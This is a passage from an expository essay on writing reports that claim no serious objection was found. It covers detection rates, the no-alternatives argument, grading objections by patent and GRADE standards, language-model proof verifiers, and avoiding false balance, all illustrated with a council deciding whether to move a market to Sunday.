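When there are no false alarms and the limits are exact, dividing the prior odds by the evidence value gives the residual odds. But each limit has to hold given everything that happened in the earlier checks, and it may not if the searches share a blind spot. For the three searches with the 60% detection rate, multiplying 1/0.4 by itself three times gives an evidence value of 15.6. The correct value is 4.7, because the second and third searches were less likely to catch an objection that earlier searches had missed.

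Zhang and colleagues also show how weak a single pass can be. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and the organiser checks one at random on each pass. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, each pass has a 1% chance of landing on it. If she also gets only 90% of her checks right, she needs 332 passes to cut her chance of missing the problem to 1 in 20. If she made no mistakes, checking all 100 requirements once would tell her whether the schedule broke any. Ines should likewise go through her whole list of stallholders rather than pick names at random.

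More checks also mean more chances to reject a sound claim. If three searchers each independently raise a false alarm for 10% of sound claims, only 73% of sound claims pass all three.

### When the missing objection is a rival theory

We can't measure how often physicists miss a better theory by planting errors for them to find. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) ask whether failing to find a rival can support a theory that has little or no direct evidence. One of their examples is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some fundamental particles get their mass. From the 1980s, particle physicists believed that no alternative to it could account for the data, so they expected the Large Hadron Collider to find evidence of it. Physicists announced the discovery of a Higgs particle in 2012.

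The argument uses four variables:

- *T* is whether the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- *F* is whether scientists have failed to find an alternative that satisfies the theoretical constraints, explains the existing data and predicts the outcomes of certain future experiments.
- *Y* is how many such alternatives there are.
- *D* is how difficult it is to find one, which also covers the scientists' ability and resources.

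Dawid and colleagues assume that the failure to find an alternative bears on the theory only through the number of alternatives, and that this number is independent of the difficulty. They also assume that having more alternatives never makes the failure or the theory's adequacy more likely, and that greater difficulty never makes the failure less likely. Finally, they assume that the reasoner considers possible at least two numbers of alternatives that differ both in how likely they make the failure and in how likely they make the theory's adequacy.

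They prove that failing to find an alternative to a theory raises the probability that the theory is adequate (P(T | F) > P(T)). The proof compares possible numbers of alternatives in pairs. In each pair, the smaller number makes both the failure and the theory's adequacy at least as likely as the larger one does, so the failure and the adequacy are evidence for each other. The theorem still holds if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as the reasoner isn't certain that there are.

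A failed search for alternatives to a theory may only slightly raise the probability that the theory is adequate. Suppose the theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or five, and is 80% likely to be adequate if it has none and 20% if it has five. Suppose also that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that scientists would miss all five alternatives 20% of the time if it is easy and 90% if it is hard. After a failed search, the probability that the theory is adequate rises from 50% to 59%, and the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 61%.

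Dawid and colleagues recognise that a failed search can be better evidence that the problem is too hard for current science than that the theory is adequate. Ines's failed search could be evidence that she isn't good at finding objections to market forecasts.

The assumption that *Y* and *D* are independent is also open to doubt, since strict constraints might both make a problem hard and leave few solutions. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proves a more general version of the theorem without this assumption.

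#### Does the argument beg the question?

A more basic complaint comes from van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, who asks why a theory's probability should depend on how many alternatives it has. Dawid and colleagues argue that scientists can't reliably pick out the true theory when others also fit the data, so their theory is more likely to be true if it has few alternatives. Van Basshuysen replies that this already treats a fact about scientists as evidence for their theory, so the proof begs the question against an empiricist who doubts that such facts can be evidence. Assuming that all the possible theories are equally likely would also connect a theory's probability to the number of alternatives, but he thinks scientists have no good reason to assume this.

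He also offers a counterexample with ten rival theories, each with a probability of 10%. Five imply some background hypothesis and five imply that it is false. If evidence rules out one of the first five, the ordinary calculation raises each of the remaining nine to 11%. Van Basshuysen argues that the four survivors that imply the background hypothesis should instead fall slightly below 10%, because that hypothesis has become less likely. But it has become less likely only because a theory that implied it was ruled out, so he counts the same evidence twice. He notes that repeating the procedure would lower the hypothesis's probability further, though nobody would have learned anything new.

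The counterexample fails, but the charge of begging the question doesn't depend on it. The charge is reasonable against anyone who uses a failed search to argue that a theory is true. It has less force against a residual probability, which is only the probability that a serious objection exists. A serious objection is by definition one that would count against Ines's claim or its support, so she doesn't need a further premise to establish that.

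Even a reader who accepts the theorem needs a prior for the number of alternatives to work out how much support it gives. Dawid and colleagues suggest looking at similar theories, since a research programme whose theories keep making successful predictions probably has few alternatives. The council's record of 100 forecasts plays the same role for Ines. Dawid and colleagues point out that philosophical theories have no record of empirical tests, so a philosopher's prior will be harder to defend. Stanford's argument about unconceived alternatives is a reason not to set the expected number too low.

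### When an objection would have been hard to find

The philosopher Elliott Sober measures the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio. For a null report this is (1 − f)/(1 − d), the probability of the report if no serious objection exists divided by its probability if one does. Ines's ratio is 2.5, but it would be 1.05 if she had only a 5% chance of finding an objection. Sober thinks absence of evidence is still evidence of absence in such a case, but so weak that ignoring it often seems harmless.

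Strevens (2008) replies in *Objective Evidence and Absence* that the ratio often has no value that scientists can agree on. His example is an expedition that fails to find fossils of a creature intermediate between two species. The chance of missing them, if the creature existed, depends on where it lived, how often its remains fossilized and where the expedition dug. Scientists who disagree about those things will disagree about whether the creature never existed or the expedition didn't look hard enough. If the expedition does find a fossil, it hardly matters how likely the find was, because there would be no fossil without the creature.

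Similarly, once Hal points out that his wholesaler doesn't deliver at weekends, the council can check that without knowing how good he is at finding objections. A null report gives readers no such fact to check, so they need the detection rate, or at least enough detail to estimate it.

#### Mayo's severity requirement

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo sets a stricter standard in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). She argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have revealed a flaw if there were one. A search with a low detection rate isn't a severe test of "no serious objection exists", whatever the prior.

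The residual probability can be low even when the search was not severe. Suppose only 1% of routine memos have a serious objection, and Ines glances at one with a 10% chance of noticing it. The residual probability is 0.9%, but it is low mainly because it was already 1% before she looked. Her search contributed almost nothing, so it fails Mayo's severity requirement. Severity alone isn't enough for the council to judge whether the memo is safe to use, because they also need the prior. A null report should therefore give the probability before the search as well as after it.

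#### Absence as a reason to investigate

Brewer argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that missing evidence can matter even when nobody expected to find it. His example is the debate over when the Earth's plates began moving. Some kinds of rock that may form only when plates move are almost entirely missing from the geological record before about a billion years ago. The geologist Robert Stern concludes that the present episode of plate movement began after that. Others reply that older rocks of these kinds may have eroded away, or that the hotter early Earth destroyed them.

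On Brewer's "Pragmatic View", geologists should treat the absence as evidence because doing so gives them assumptions to investigate, such as whether erosion destroys all these rocks at the same rate. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't make Stern's conclusion more probable. Stern argues that the rocks would have survived. He says the different kinds erode differently, so heavy erosion would have disrupted the match between their frequencies over time, but geologists still observe a match. He is arguing for a high detection rate, which the probabilistic account requires.

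Brewer's suggestion is still useful after a weak search. Ines can list reasons she might have missed a serious objection. Perhaps the neighbouring town never published its second-year figures, or the traders who lost money have left the area. Each reason gives the council something specific to check.

### When nobody knows the detection rate

If Ines has no good estimate of her detection rate, she should give a range and show how the answer changes across it. The table assumes no false alarms.

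| Prior probability | d = 20% | d = 40% | d = 60% | d = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| 30% | 26% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| 50% | 44% | 38% | 29% | 17% |

She can build the range from what she knows about each part of her search. She and Marek had about an 80% chance of finding a serious objection if somebody had published it. If about half of such objections get published, the literature search alone has a detection rate of 40%. If the attempts to construct an objection would, at best, catch half of what the literature search missed, they would add up to 30 points, for a total of 70%. With a 30% prior, the residual probability is then between 11% and 20%.

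When a method's detection rate is uncertain, averaging the possible rates gives the right answer for a single search if the prior probability of a serious objection is the same for each rate. For repeated searches, it overstates how much their failure shows. Suppose Ines thinks her method is equally likely to detect 30% or 90% of serious objections. The average is 60%, and three independent searches at that rate would all miss a serious objection with probability 0.064, leaving a 3% probability that one exists. But the method's true rate is the same in all three searches, so the probability of three misses has to be calculated separately for 30% and 90% and then averaged. The result is 0.17, which leaves a 7% probability that a serious objection exists.

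A councillor can also work backwards from the risk she would accept. If *r* is the highest residual probability she would tolerate and there are no false alarms, the search needs a detection rate of at least

d = 1 − [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − p) / p].

With a 30% prior and a 5% limit, the required detection rate is 88%. She may not know whether Ines's rate is 40% or 70%, but she can still judge that it is probably below 88% and ask for another search by someone who knows different things.

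## Grade the strongest objection found

Ines can now tell the council how she searched and how likely it is that she missed a serious objection. She still has to describe the strongest objection she found and grade it, so that a councillor can check her judgement that it isn't serious.

Patent examiners already do something like this when they search for prior art, meaning earlier publications which show that an invention is not new or is too obvious to deserve a patent. When examiners at the European Patent Office (EPO) find nothing that counts against an application, they still cite the nearest thing they found wherever possible, according to the EPO's *Closest prior art and its effects on the search*. They choose the earlier solution to the same problem that is technically closest to the applicant's. If they can't find one, they cite a similar solution to a closely related problem.

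Ines can follow the same rule. If all the objections she found are minor, she should name the one that came closest to changing her claim. If they all failed, she should name the one that came closest to succeeding.

### Two questions for every objection

For each objection, Ines should ask whether it holds and, if it does, what has to change in the claim. An objection that doesn't hold has failed, however many people repeat it. One that holds is fatal if she has to withdraw the claim, serious if she has to weaken it or the council should act differently, and minor if nothing has to change. If she can't answer either question, the objection is unresolved. A fatal objection also counts as serious, so reporting no serious objection means that the search found neither kind.

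She should check whether an objection holds before working out its consequences. Otherwise she could spend an afternoon estimating how a lack of Sunday buses would affect takings, only to find that the buses do run. She should also try to correct a careless objection before rejecting it. If the buses run only half as often on Sundays, a corrected version of the objection in the letter to the paper holds, and she should grade that version separately.

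Suppose Ines claims that moving the market to Sunday will raise the stallholders' total takings, and her search turns up five objections.

| Objection | Does it hold? | What has to change? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbouring town's 12% rise was a misprint, and its takings fell by 2% | Yes | Ines has to withdraw the claim, because the rise was her only evidence | Fatal |
| The only car park near the square is shut on Sundays | Yes | The claim becomes "if the council opens the car park" | Serious |
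| Hal's wholesaler doesn't deliver at weekends, so his fish stall would take less | Yes | Nothing, because one stall hardly affects the total | Minor |
| No buses run on Sundays | No, the letter-writer used an old timetable | Nothing | Failed |
| The neighbouring town's gain disappeared in the second year | Unknown, because the market manager has not replied | If it holds, "will raise takings" becomes "may raise takings for a year" | Unresolved |

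Ines could not write a null report if the misprint or the car park were on her list. Without them, she could write, "The strongest valid objection I found is that the fish stall would take less. I graded it minor because it affects one stall out of 40." She would still have to mention the second-year figures.

Now suppose she claims that *every* stallholder will take more. Hal is a counterexample, so she has to weaken the claim to "nearly every stallholder", and his objection goes from minor to serious. She should therefore quote the exact wording of the claim next to the grade.

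An unresolved objection can matter more than all the objections she might have missed. If there is a 20% chance that the second-year gain disappeared, and a separate 15% chance that she missed some other serious objection, the chance of at least one serious objection is 1 − 0.8 × 0.85, or 32%. She should therefore report how serious the objection would be if it held, how likely that is, and what would settle it. EPO guidance from 2023 similarly told searchers to cite borderline documents more readily, so that the examiners who decide on the patent could consider them fully.

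### How patent examiners grade threats

A patent application contains numbered claims, each defining something the applicant wants to protect. For international applications, the World Intellectual Property Organization's *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines* set out what an examiner should record about the search. She lists the technical fields she searched, and any claims she did not search, with the reason. If she lists keywords, she has to give the words themselves, not just "keywords searched". When she looks for other versions of a cited patent and a standard database has none, she writes "NONE" so the applicant knows she looked. European search reports also list the fields searched, although the European Patent Convention doesn't require it, according to the European Patent Office's *Technical fields searched*.

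The examiner then gives each document a category. EPO's *Categories of documents (X, Y, P, A, D, etc.)* defines the two that count against an application. A category X document shows by itself that a claimed invention is not new or is too obvious. A category Y document makes the invention obvious only in combination with another document, and only if combining them would be obvious to a skilled person. Category A is for background documents that do not count against the claim.

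One document can have different categories for different claims. In an example from the EPO's *Relationship between documents and claims*, a 1990 patent document is in category X for claim 1, Y for claims 2 to 5 and A for claims 6 to 10. The grade of Hal's objection about his fish stall also depends on the claim it is raised against.

### How GRADE adds up limitations

GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of a body of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Assessing the certainty of the evidence in systematic reviews* (Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt, 2025) recommends that reviewers use it to account for the limitations of their evidence in their conclusions.

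In a table from the RECOVER Initiative, which publishes guidelines on resuscitating animals, evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. A serious limitation lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. The limitations include risk of bias, inconsistent or imprecise results, and indirectness, meaning that the evidence concerns different patients or treatments from the ones in question. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* also lists publication bias, along with reasons to raise the rating, such as a large effect. Reviewers rate each important outcome separately, so the same trials could provide high certainty about survival and low certainty about pain.

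A limitation that GRADE rates "serious" is not always a serious objection to a claim. If the limitation lowers the certainty of trial evidence from high to moderate, a reviewer has to weaken "we are highly certain that the drug works" but can keep "the drug probably works".

GRADE is better than the patent categories at showing how limitations accumulate, but a patent report makes it easier to see which document counts against which claim. Ines's report is more like the patent report, because the council needs to know which objection to check.

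### Find the errors first, then grade them

Language models can answer the same two questions about an objection. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, describe OSVerify, an October 2026 system that checks solutions to mathematical problems in five steps:

1. A language model splits the solution in two at a suitable point, then splits each part again unless it is already simple enough. Together with the whole solution, this gives up to seven pieces.
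2. The proposer looks for errors in each piece, with the problem and the full solution in view. For a specific error, it has to quote the text, explain what is wrong and trace the effect on the result.
3. The validator receives one proposed error at a time. It labels the error "not real", "minor" or "substantial", which means serious enough to reject the solution.
4. The validator labels each error 16 times, and the share of "substantial" labels is the error's score.
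5. The solution's score is that of its worst error, or zero if the proposer found none. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

The "not real" label corresponds to a failed objection, and "substantial" covers both serious and fatal ones. The validator has no "unresolved" label, but if it labels an error "substantial" in eight of 16 attempts, a person should probably treat that error as unresolved.

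OSVerify separates the steps because checking a particular error should be easier than searching a whole solution for one. Nie and colleagues tested this idea with the model gpt-oss-120b on research-level problems. They measured AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen bad item worse than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors.

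That comparison uses labels from two sources. People labelled the solutions as valid or invalid, while another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the errors. Some of the gain could come from this difference, so the results for complete solutions are better evidence. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. In the simpler method, the model judged each whole solution 16 times and Nie and colleagues counted the votes.

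| Problems | Votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training for the validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify would leave experts with 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than voting would, or 57% fewer with the trained validator. Increasing the number of votes on the whole solution from 16 to 64 left the detection rate on Putnam100 at about 40%.

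Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds for these results using the same solutions they tested, which could make the results look better than they are. But when they set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions, OSVerify still rejected 45 of the 58 invalid test solutions and only two of the 50 valid ones.

A pass from OSVerify is a null report, and a fairly weak one on research problems. OSVerify detects 58% of invalid solutions and wrongly flags 5% of valid ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that the solution is invalid by 0.42/0.95, or about 0.44.

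Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify with stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in some area of mathematics. OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after the corrections, so the mistakes are minor objections to those conclusions. They could still be serious for a mathematician who relies on a step that had to change.

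### Decide separately how strict to be

For each set of problems, Nie and colleagues gave the validator a fixed written policy on what counts as substantial. On Hard2Verify, leaving out a difficult argument that the proof needs is substantial even if the final answer is right. On FirstProof-Eval, where experts accept a sketch, the same gap is minor if the solution gives a coherent route and nobody has shown that the route fails.

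They also told the validator that wrongly rejecting a solution is worse than missing an error. That makes sense for someone looking for rare valid proofs, but a council about to move its market might rather hear a few objections that turn out to be false than miss a real one.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for errors in a proof first and decides how strictly to judge them in a separate step. A language model rewrites the proof as self-contained blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and reasoning in ordinary language. The model then checks each block separately, assuming that the blocks it relies on are correct. Finally, a separate call to a language model, the calibrator, receives the full list of errors and a description of how strict to be, and gives the verdict. The process can run several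 times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

In one proof, an early block showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later block used this result as though it meant that every nonzero number in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The model caught the mistake by comparing the two statements, without having to follow the rest of the proof.

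Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 research proofs in which referees had identified 24 errors. One run found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% when the model read the original proofs. With each method, about three-quarters of the reported errors were ones the referees had found. On competition problems, the method did worse without the calibrator, which suggests that the separate step helps. On 100 mathematics papers with 109 known errors, the full method still missed about 40% of the errors after eight runs.

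Grading objections separately from finding them is useful for a null report too. If Ines keeps her list of objections apart from her grades, a stricter councillor can regrade the list without repeating the search.

### When minor objections add up

OSVerify gives a solution the score of its worst error, so ten minor errors count for no more than one. This is often reasonable for a proof, because a harmless slip usually stays harmless when there are nine others. It is less reasonable for a forecast. Suppose Ines expects takings to rise by 12%, but inflation accounts for three points of that, a rival Sunday market would take away four, and losing regulars who go to church would take away five. Each objection alone leaves some rise, so each is minor if she claims only that takings will go up, but together they cancel the whole 12%.

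Two facts can also make a serious objection together when neither does alone. Suppose one of the market's two butchers won't trade on Sundays and the other retires in June. Either fact alone leaves the market with a butcher on Sundays, but together they leave it with none after June. Patent examiners use category Y for combinations like this. In GRADE, one serious limitation takes trial evidence from high to moderate, and two take it to low.

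After grading each objection, Ines should assume that all the minor ones hold at once and ask again how the claim has to change. If she has to weaken it, she should report the combination as a serious objection. She should also avoid counting the same loss twice, since some of the churchgoers might be the customers she expects to lose to the rival market.

### When the threshold moves

Suppose Ines wrote before her search that she would give up the claim if the neighbouring town's rise was below 5% after inflation. The rise was 4%. She decides, perhaps rightly, that 4% is still worth having and that the objection is minor.

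Even so, Ines should date the original threshold and report both grades: "Serious by the limit I set on 20 February; minor by the limit I now prefer, for this reason." She could also avoid the objection by changing the claim from "will raise takings" to "may raise takings". Patent applicants can amend their claims to narrow them, and Ines can do the same if she reports both the old wording and the new.

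*GRADE Certainty Ratings* (2025) explains that reviewers who use GRADE rate certainty against a threshold or range they have chosen. The same trials might make them confident that a drug lowers blood pressure but doubtful that the reduction is large enough to matter.

A second grader also gives some protection. In *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), five AI critics look for a paper's unstated limitations and rate each as major or minor. An AI advocate for the paper argues back. A "panel" then reviews every surviving criticism and can reject it or downgrade it with an explanation. Without the panel, the share of criticisms that matched ones from reviewers or later papers fell from 40% to 35%.

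The panel is a single call to a language model that considers all five points of view, so it is less independent than it sounds. Ines can get a more independent check by giving Marek her objections and her original threshold, but not her grades. If his grades differ from hers, she should report both.

### When a model notices a flaw and accepts the text anyway

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each, either by deleting a phrase or by swapping key words. They then asked six models whether each definition was correct and why. (They counted GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning as two models.)

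Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 63.0% of the false definitions. It rejected 83.2% of those with swapped words but 48.4% of those with a missing phrase. Ejaz and colleagues read 50 of its wrong acceptances and found that 31 addressed the flaw but treated it as acceptable.

One definition was of demand paging, in which a computer moves pages of data from auxiliary storage to main storage only when it needs them. The false version left out "to main storage". Opus accepted this version, but filled in the missing words in its own explanation, where it described the pages going into main memory. Some of the shortened definitions might satisfy a reasonable reader, so not every acceptance shows bad judgement.

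The other five models rejected 90–96% of the false definitions, but they also rejected 62–84% of the correct ones. GPT-5.2 with reasoning mainly had trouble judging what had to change. In 31 of 50 wrong rejections, it made a coherent criticism but required more of the definition than was necessary. For each of the other models, including Opus, at least 43 of 50 wrong rejections rested on misreadings or invented faults.

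These rates also show how much an acceptance lowers the odds of a flaw. Opus wrongly rejected 25.4% of the correct definitions, so its acceptance multiplies those odds by 0.37/0.746, or about 0.5. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the factor is 0.039/0.332, or about 0.12. Its acceptance is much stronger evidence that a definition is correct, though it accepts only a third of correct definitions.

Rejecting a text whenever a model mentions a flaw would be too harsh. Nie and colleagues tried rejecting a solution if any of 16 judgements went against it. On Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, this rejected more than 10% of the valid solutions with each of their two models.

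A better remedy is for Ines to ask the model to list every possible flaw in her memo and quote the exact words, rather than give one overall verdict. She can then have it grade each flaw in a fresh session under a written policy. To catch omissions, she can also supply a list of what a complete argument should contain. If any flaw is graded serious or fatal, she can't report that she found no serious objection. The model may still wrongly grade a flaw as minor, but the flaw stays on the list, where a councillor can see it and disagree.

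## Mention well-known objections that fail without false balance

Ines graded the letter about Sunday buses as a failed objection because the letter-writer had used an old timetable. Most of the councillors have read the letter, so if her report leaves it out, they may suspect she never looked at the local paper and wonder what else she missed. But if she describes the letter-writer's case at length and gives the bus company's reply the same space, they may think people still disagree about whether the buses run. That would be false balance, which means presenting two sides as comparably supported when the evidence strongly favours one.

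### Which failed objections to include

Ines should include a failed objection if a reader who has heard it would doubt a report that left it out. The letter passes that test. She also checked whether an old bylaw bans Sunday stalls in the square and found that the council had repealed it. Nobody else has mentioned the bylaw, so she can leave it in her search log, where anyone who thinks of it later can find the answer.

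Whether an objection is well known depends on who will read the report. Councillors read the local paper, but stallholders may be more worried about a rumour that Sunday pitches will cost double. Hal can tell her which objections people at the market keep repeating.

The rule applies only to objections that fail. An objection that holds, or that Ines can't grade, may belong in the report even if it isn't well known.

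Research on persuasion gives similar advice for a different reason. The dissertation *Argumentative Message Structure and Prior Familiarity as Predictors of Source Credibility* concludes that a two-sided message should leave out opposing arguments its audience doesn't already know. An advocate could use that advice to hide a serious objection, but Ines can't use her rule that way because it applies only to objections that fail.

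Mentioning a false claim can also make it seem truer to readers. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, more than 90% of the participants accepted climate science, yet a single repetition made sceptical claims seem truer to them. Ines should therefore state the objection about the buses once, without repeating it in a heading or the summary.

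### What a comment from each side does to readers

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether exact figures protect readers from false balance. He analysed answers from 393 people in the United States. Each read one statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed with it. Some also read short comments from two economists, one who agreed and one who disagreed.

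| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why US median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

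On the first two statements, people who read the comments perceived less agreement among the economists than people who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the other two statements, where the panel was divided, the comments made little difference to perceived agreement. It also didn't matter whether the percentages came before or after the comments.

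In three earlier experiments, Koehler asked people to estimate the overall review scores of ten unnamed films. Critics had mostly liked five of the films and were divided over the other five. Everyone saw how many reviews were positive, mixed or negative, and some also read excerpts from the best and the worst review. The excerpts made people distinguish less sharply between the two groups of films, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was largest when people had to pay attention to each excerpt by rating it first. Even then, they gave the well-liked films an average score of 84, compared with 89 from people who saw only the counts.

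These effects are modest, and the experiments avoided subjects people have strong opinions about. More importantly for Ines, nobody told the participants what was wrong with the minority's comment. The experiments show what happens when a writer quotes both sides and leaves readers to weigh them using the numbers.

### Whether a statement about the evidence repairs the damage

Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on climate change, a subject Koehler had not tested. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of how far experts agree, even when the consensus view appeared beside it. It made no difference whether the contrarian was an expert. But reading a statement about the weight of evidence afterwards helped. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, emphasising the broader consensus reduced the weight readers gave to the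 contrarians.

A statement can reduce the distortion without removing it, so this result is consistent with Koehler's. He gave all his participants the exact percentages and varied the comments, and they still misjudged the agreement. He therefore measured the distortion that remains when readers have the figures, while Imundo and Rapp measured how much a statement helps after readers have seen the contrarian view.

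Telling readers about a scientific consensus may change what they think experts believe without changing what they themselves support. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, messages about the scientific consensus on vaccines raised people's estimates of that consensus by about ten percentage points, but the study found no causal evidence that this increased support for vaccination.

A writer can also warn readers about false balance in advance. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. Some versions had three advocates of vaccination and three opponents, and others had five advocates and one opponent. Outnumbering the opponents had no detectable benefit, even when every guest spoke. A short explanation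 of false balance before the discussion reduced the damage the opponents did, whether or not an advocate answered them.

The finding about outnumbering is itself a null report. The first of the three experiments had 101 participants, and Schmid and colleagues had calculated that 100 would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.34, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. The benefit of the warning may also be limited to highly educated people, such as the university students they tested.

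### Answer the objection or leave it out

Persuasion researchers call a message one-sided if it ignores opposing arguments and two-sided if it discusses them. Some two-sided messages answer those arguments, while others only mention them. Daniel O'Keefe compared both kinds with one-sided messages in a 1999 meta-analysis, which he summarises in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002).

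| Compared with ignoring the opposing argument | Studies | Average effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning it and answering it | 42 | *r* = 0.08 |
| Mentioning it without answering it | 65 | *r* = −0.05 |

If half of all readers are persuaded overall, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that 54% of those who saw the objection answered were persuaded, compared with 46% of those who saw a one-sided message. When the message only mentions the objection, about 47.5% would be persuaded, compared with about 52.5% for a one-sided message.

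Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, checked an earlier meta-analysis against 17 new messages and found the same order. Answering the other side persuaded best, ignoring it came second, and mentioning it without answering it came last. Another review, *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages*, also found this order, though it probably counted many of the same studies as O'Keefe.

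All this research measured persuasion, so it doesn't show that readers end up with more accurate beliefs. A misleading answer that won people over would count as a success. But the research suggests that Ines won't usually make her report less convincing by raising a failed objection and explaining why it fails. If she writes only that "some residents have raised concerns about buses", she gives the council a reason to doubt the claim but no way to judge it.

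### How to write it

An entry for a failed objection should give its best version, the exact step where it fails, and how settled that failure is. Ines could write:

> A letter in the local paper said shoppers could not reach a Sunday market because no buses run on Sundays. The letter relied on last year's timetable. Buses now run on Sundays, and during market hours they are as frequent as on Saturdays. The bus company confirmed this on 4 March, and the new timetable lasts until December.

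The letter-writer said only that there were no buses. A stronger objection is that there are *fewer* buses on Sundays, which could also keep shoppers away. Ines's entry answers both objections by comparing the two days. It also shows the council that the objection would hold if the company cut the Sunday service in December.

How certain it is that an objection fails depends on the evidence against it. If the evidence is a timetable, anyone can check it. If it is a published reply, Ines should say whether the objection's defenders have answered it. If it is the opinion of specialists whose reasoning she can't assess, she should say so and give numbers if she has them, because "some experts disagree" could mean that 80% agree or that 98% do. *The gateway (mis)belief model* cites an experiment in which suggesting that 80% of scientists agreed, rather than 98%, significantly reduced support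 for environmental policies.

The entry should come after the one for the strongest objection that holds, and be shorter. Koehler's results are a reason not to quote the letter-writer and the bus company side by side. Ines can also explain why the entry is there: "I include this because many readers will have seen the letter." The experiments did not test this sentence, but it partly serves the same purpose as Schmid and colleagues' warning, since readers learn from it that the objection is included because it is well known.

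### When "failed" only means unpopular

If you grade an objection as failed, the council may stop thinking about it, so a wrong grade can lead them to overlook a serious objection even though the report mentions it.

One way to make that mistake is to answer only a weak version of the objection. If Ines had shown that some buses run on Sundays, without checking how many, she would have refuted the letter but left the better objection unanswered. Harmonic's model Aristotle did something similar when it proved an easier version of Erdős's problem.

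Another mistake is to treat an unpopular objection as a refuted one. Before October 2026, someone writing about the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis could have dismissed doubts about it because most people in the field seemed to believe it, but those doubts turned out to be right.

A writer can test whether an objection has failed by taking the explanation of why it fails and deleting everything about who accepts or rejects the objection and how many people do. The objection has failed if what remains identifies a false premise or a step that doesn't follow, and also defeats the best version its defenders could give. If nothing remains, the writer has shown only that the objection is unpopular. If something remains but the defenders have an unanswered reply, the objection is unresolved.

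#### A factual example

Suppose the claim is that human activity has caused most of the global warming since the mid-twentieth century. A familiar objection is that the climate changed long before people burned coal, so the present warming could be natural too. The premise is true, but it doesn't show that the present warming is natural.

A better version of the objection specifies the cause. If the cause is the sun, satellites should have recorded rising solar output since measurements began in the late 1970s. They have found no upward trend, although the Earth has warmed. A brighter sun would also have warmed the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, but the stratosphere has cooled. If the cause is heat coming out of the oceans, the oceans should have lost heat, but they have gained it.

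None of these answers mentions the roughly 97% of scientific reports that, according to Koehler, support the claim. All three versions of the objection therefore fail. If a defender proposes another natural cause, that proposal would need a separate answer.

#### A moral example

Suppose the claim is that it is wrong to keep farm animals in painful conditions to make meat cheaper. One objection is that animals eat each other. This objection fails because, if people were allowed to do whatever animals do, they could kill their rivals' infants, as male lions do. Hardly anyone who raises the objection would accept that.

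Another objection is that we owe duties only to beings who can have duties in return, which farm animals can't. An audience of animal-welfare campaigners might reject this unanimously, but the test requires deleting their agreement, which leaves the reply that babies can't have duties either. Defenders can answer that babies will grow up to have them, or that the rules should protect every member of a species that normally can, but critics dispute both answers. The disagreement is about which moral principle to accept, so the objection is unresolved, and a writer who rejects the principle should say so instead of saying the objection fails.

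The same goes for the councillor who thinks Sunday should be a day of rest. If Ines's only answer is that hardly anybody believes that any more, she has no answer left once she deletes it. Her report should keep the condition that the council puts takings ahead of keeping Sunday free of trade.

#### What the test leaves out

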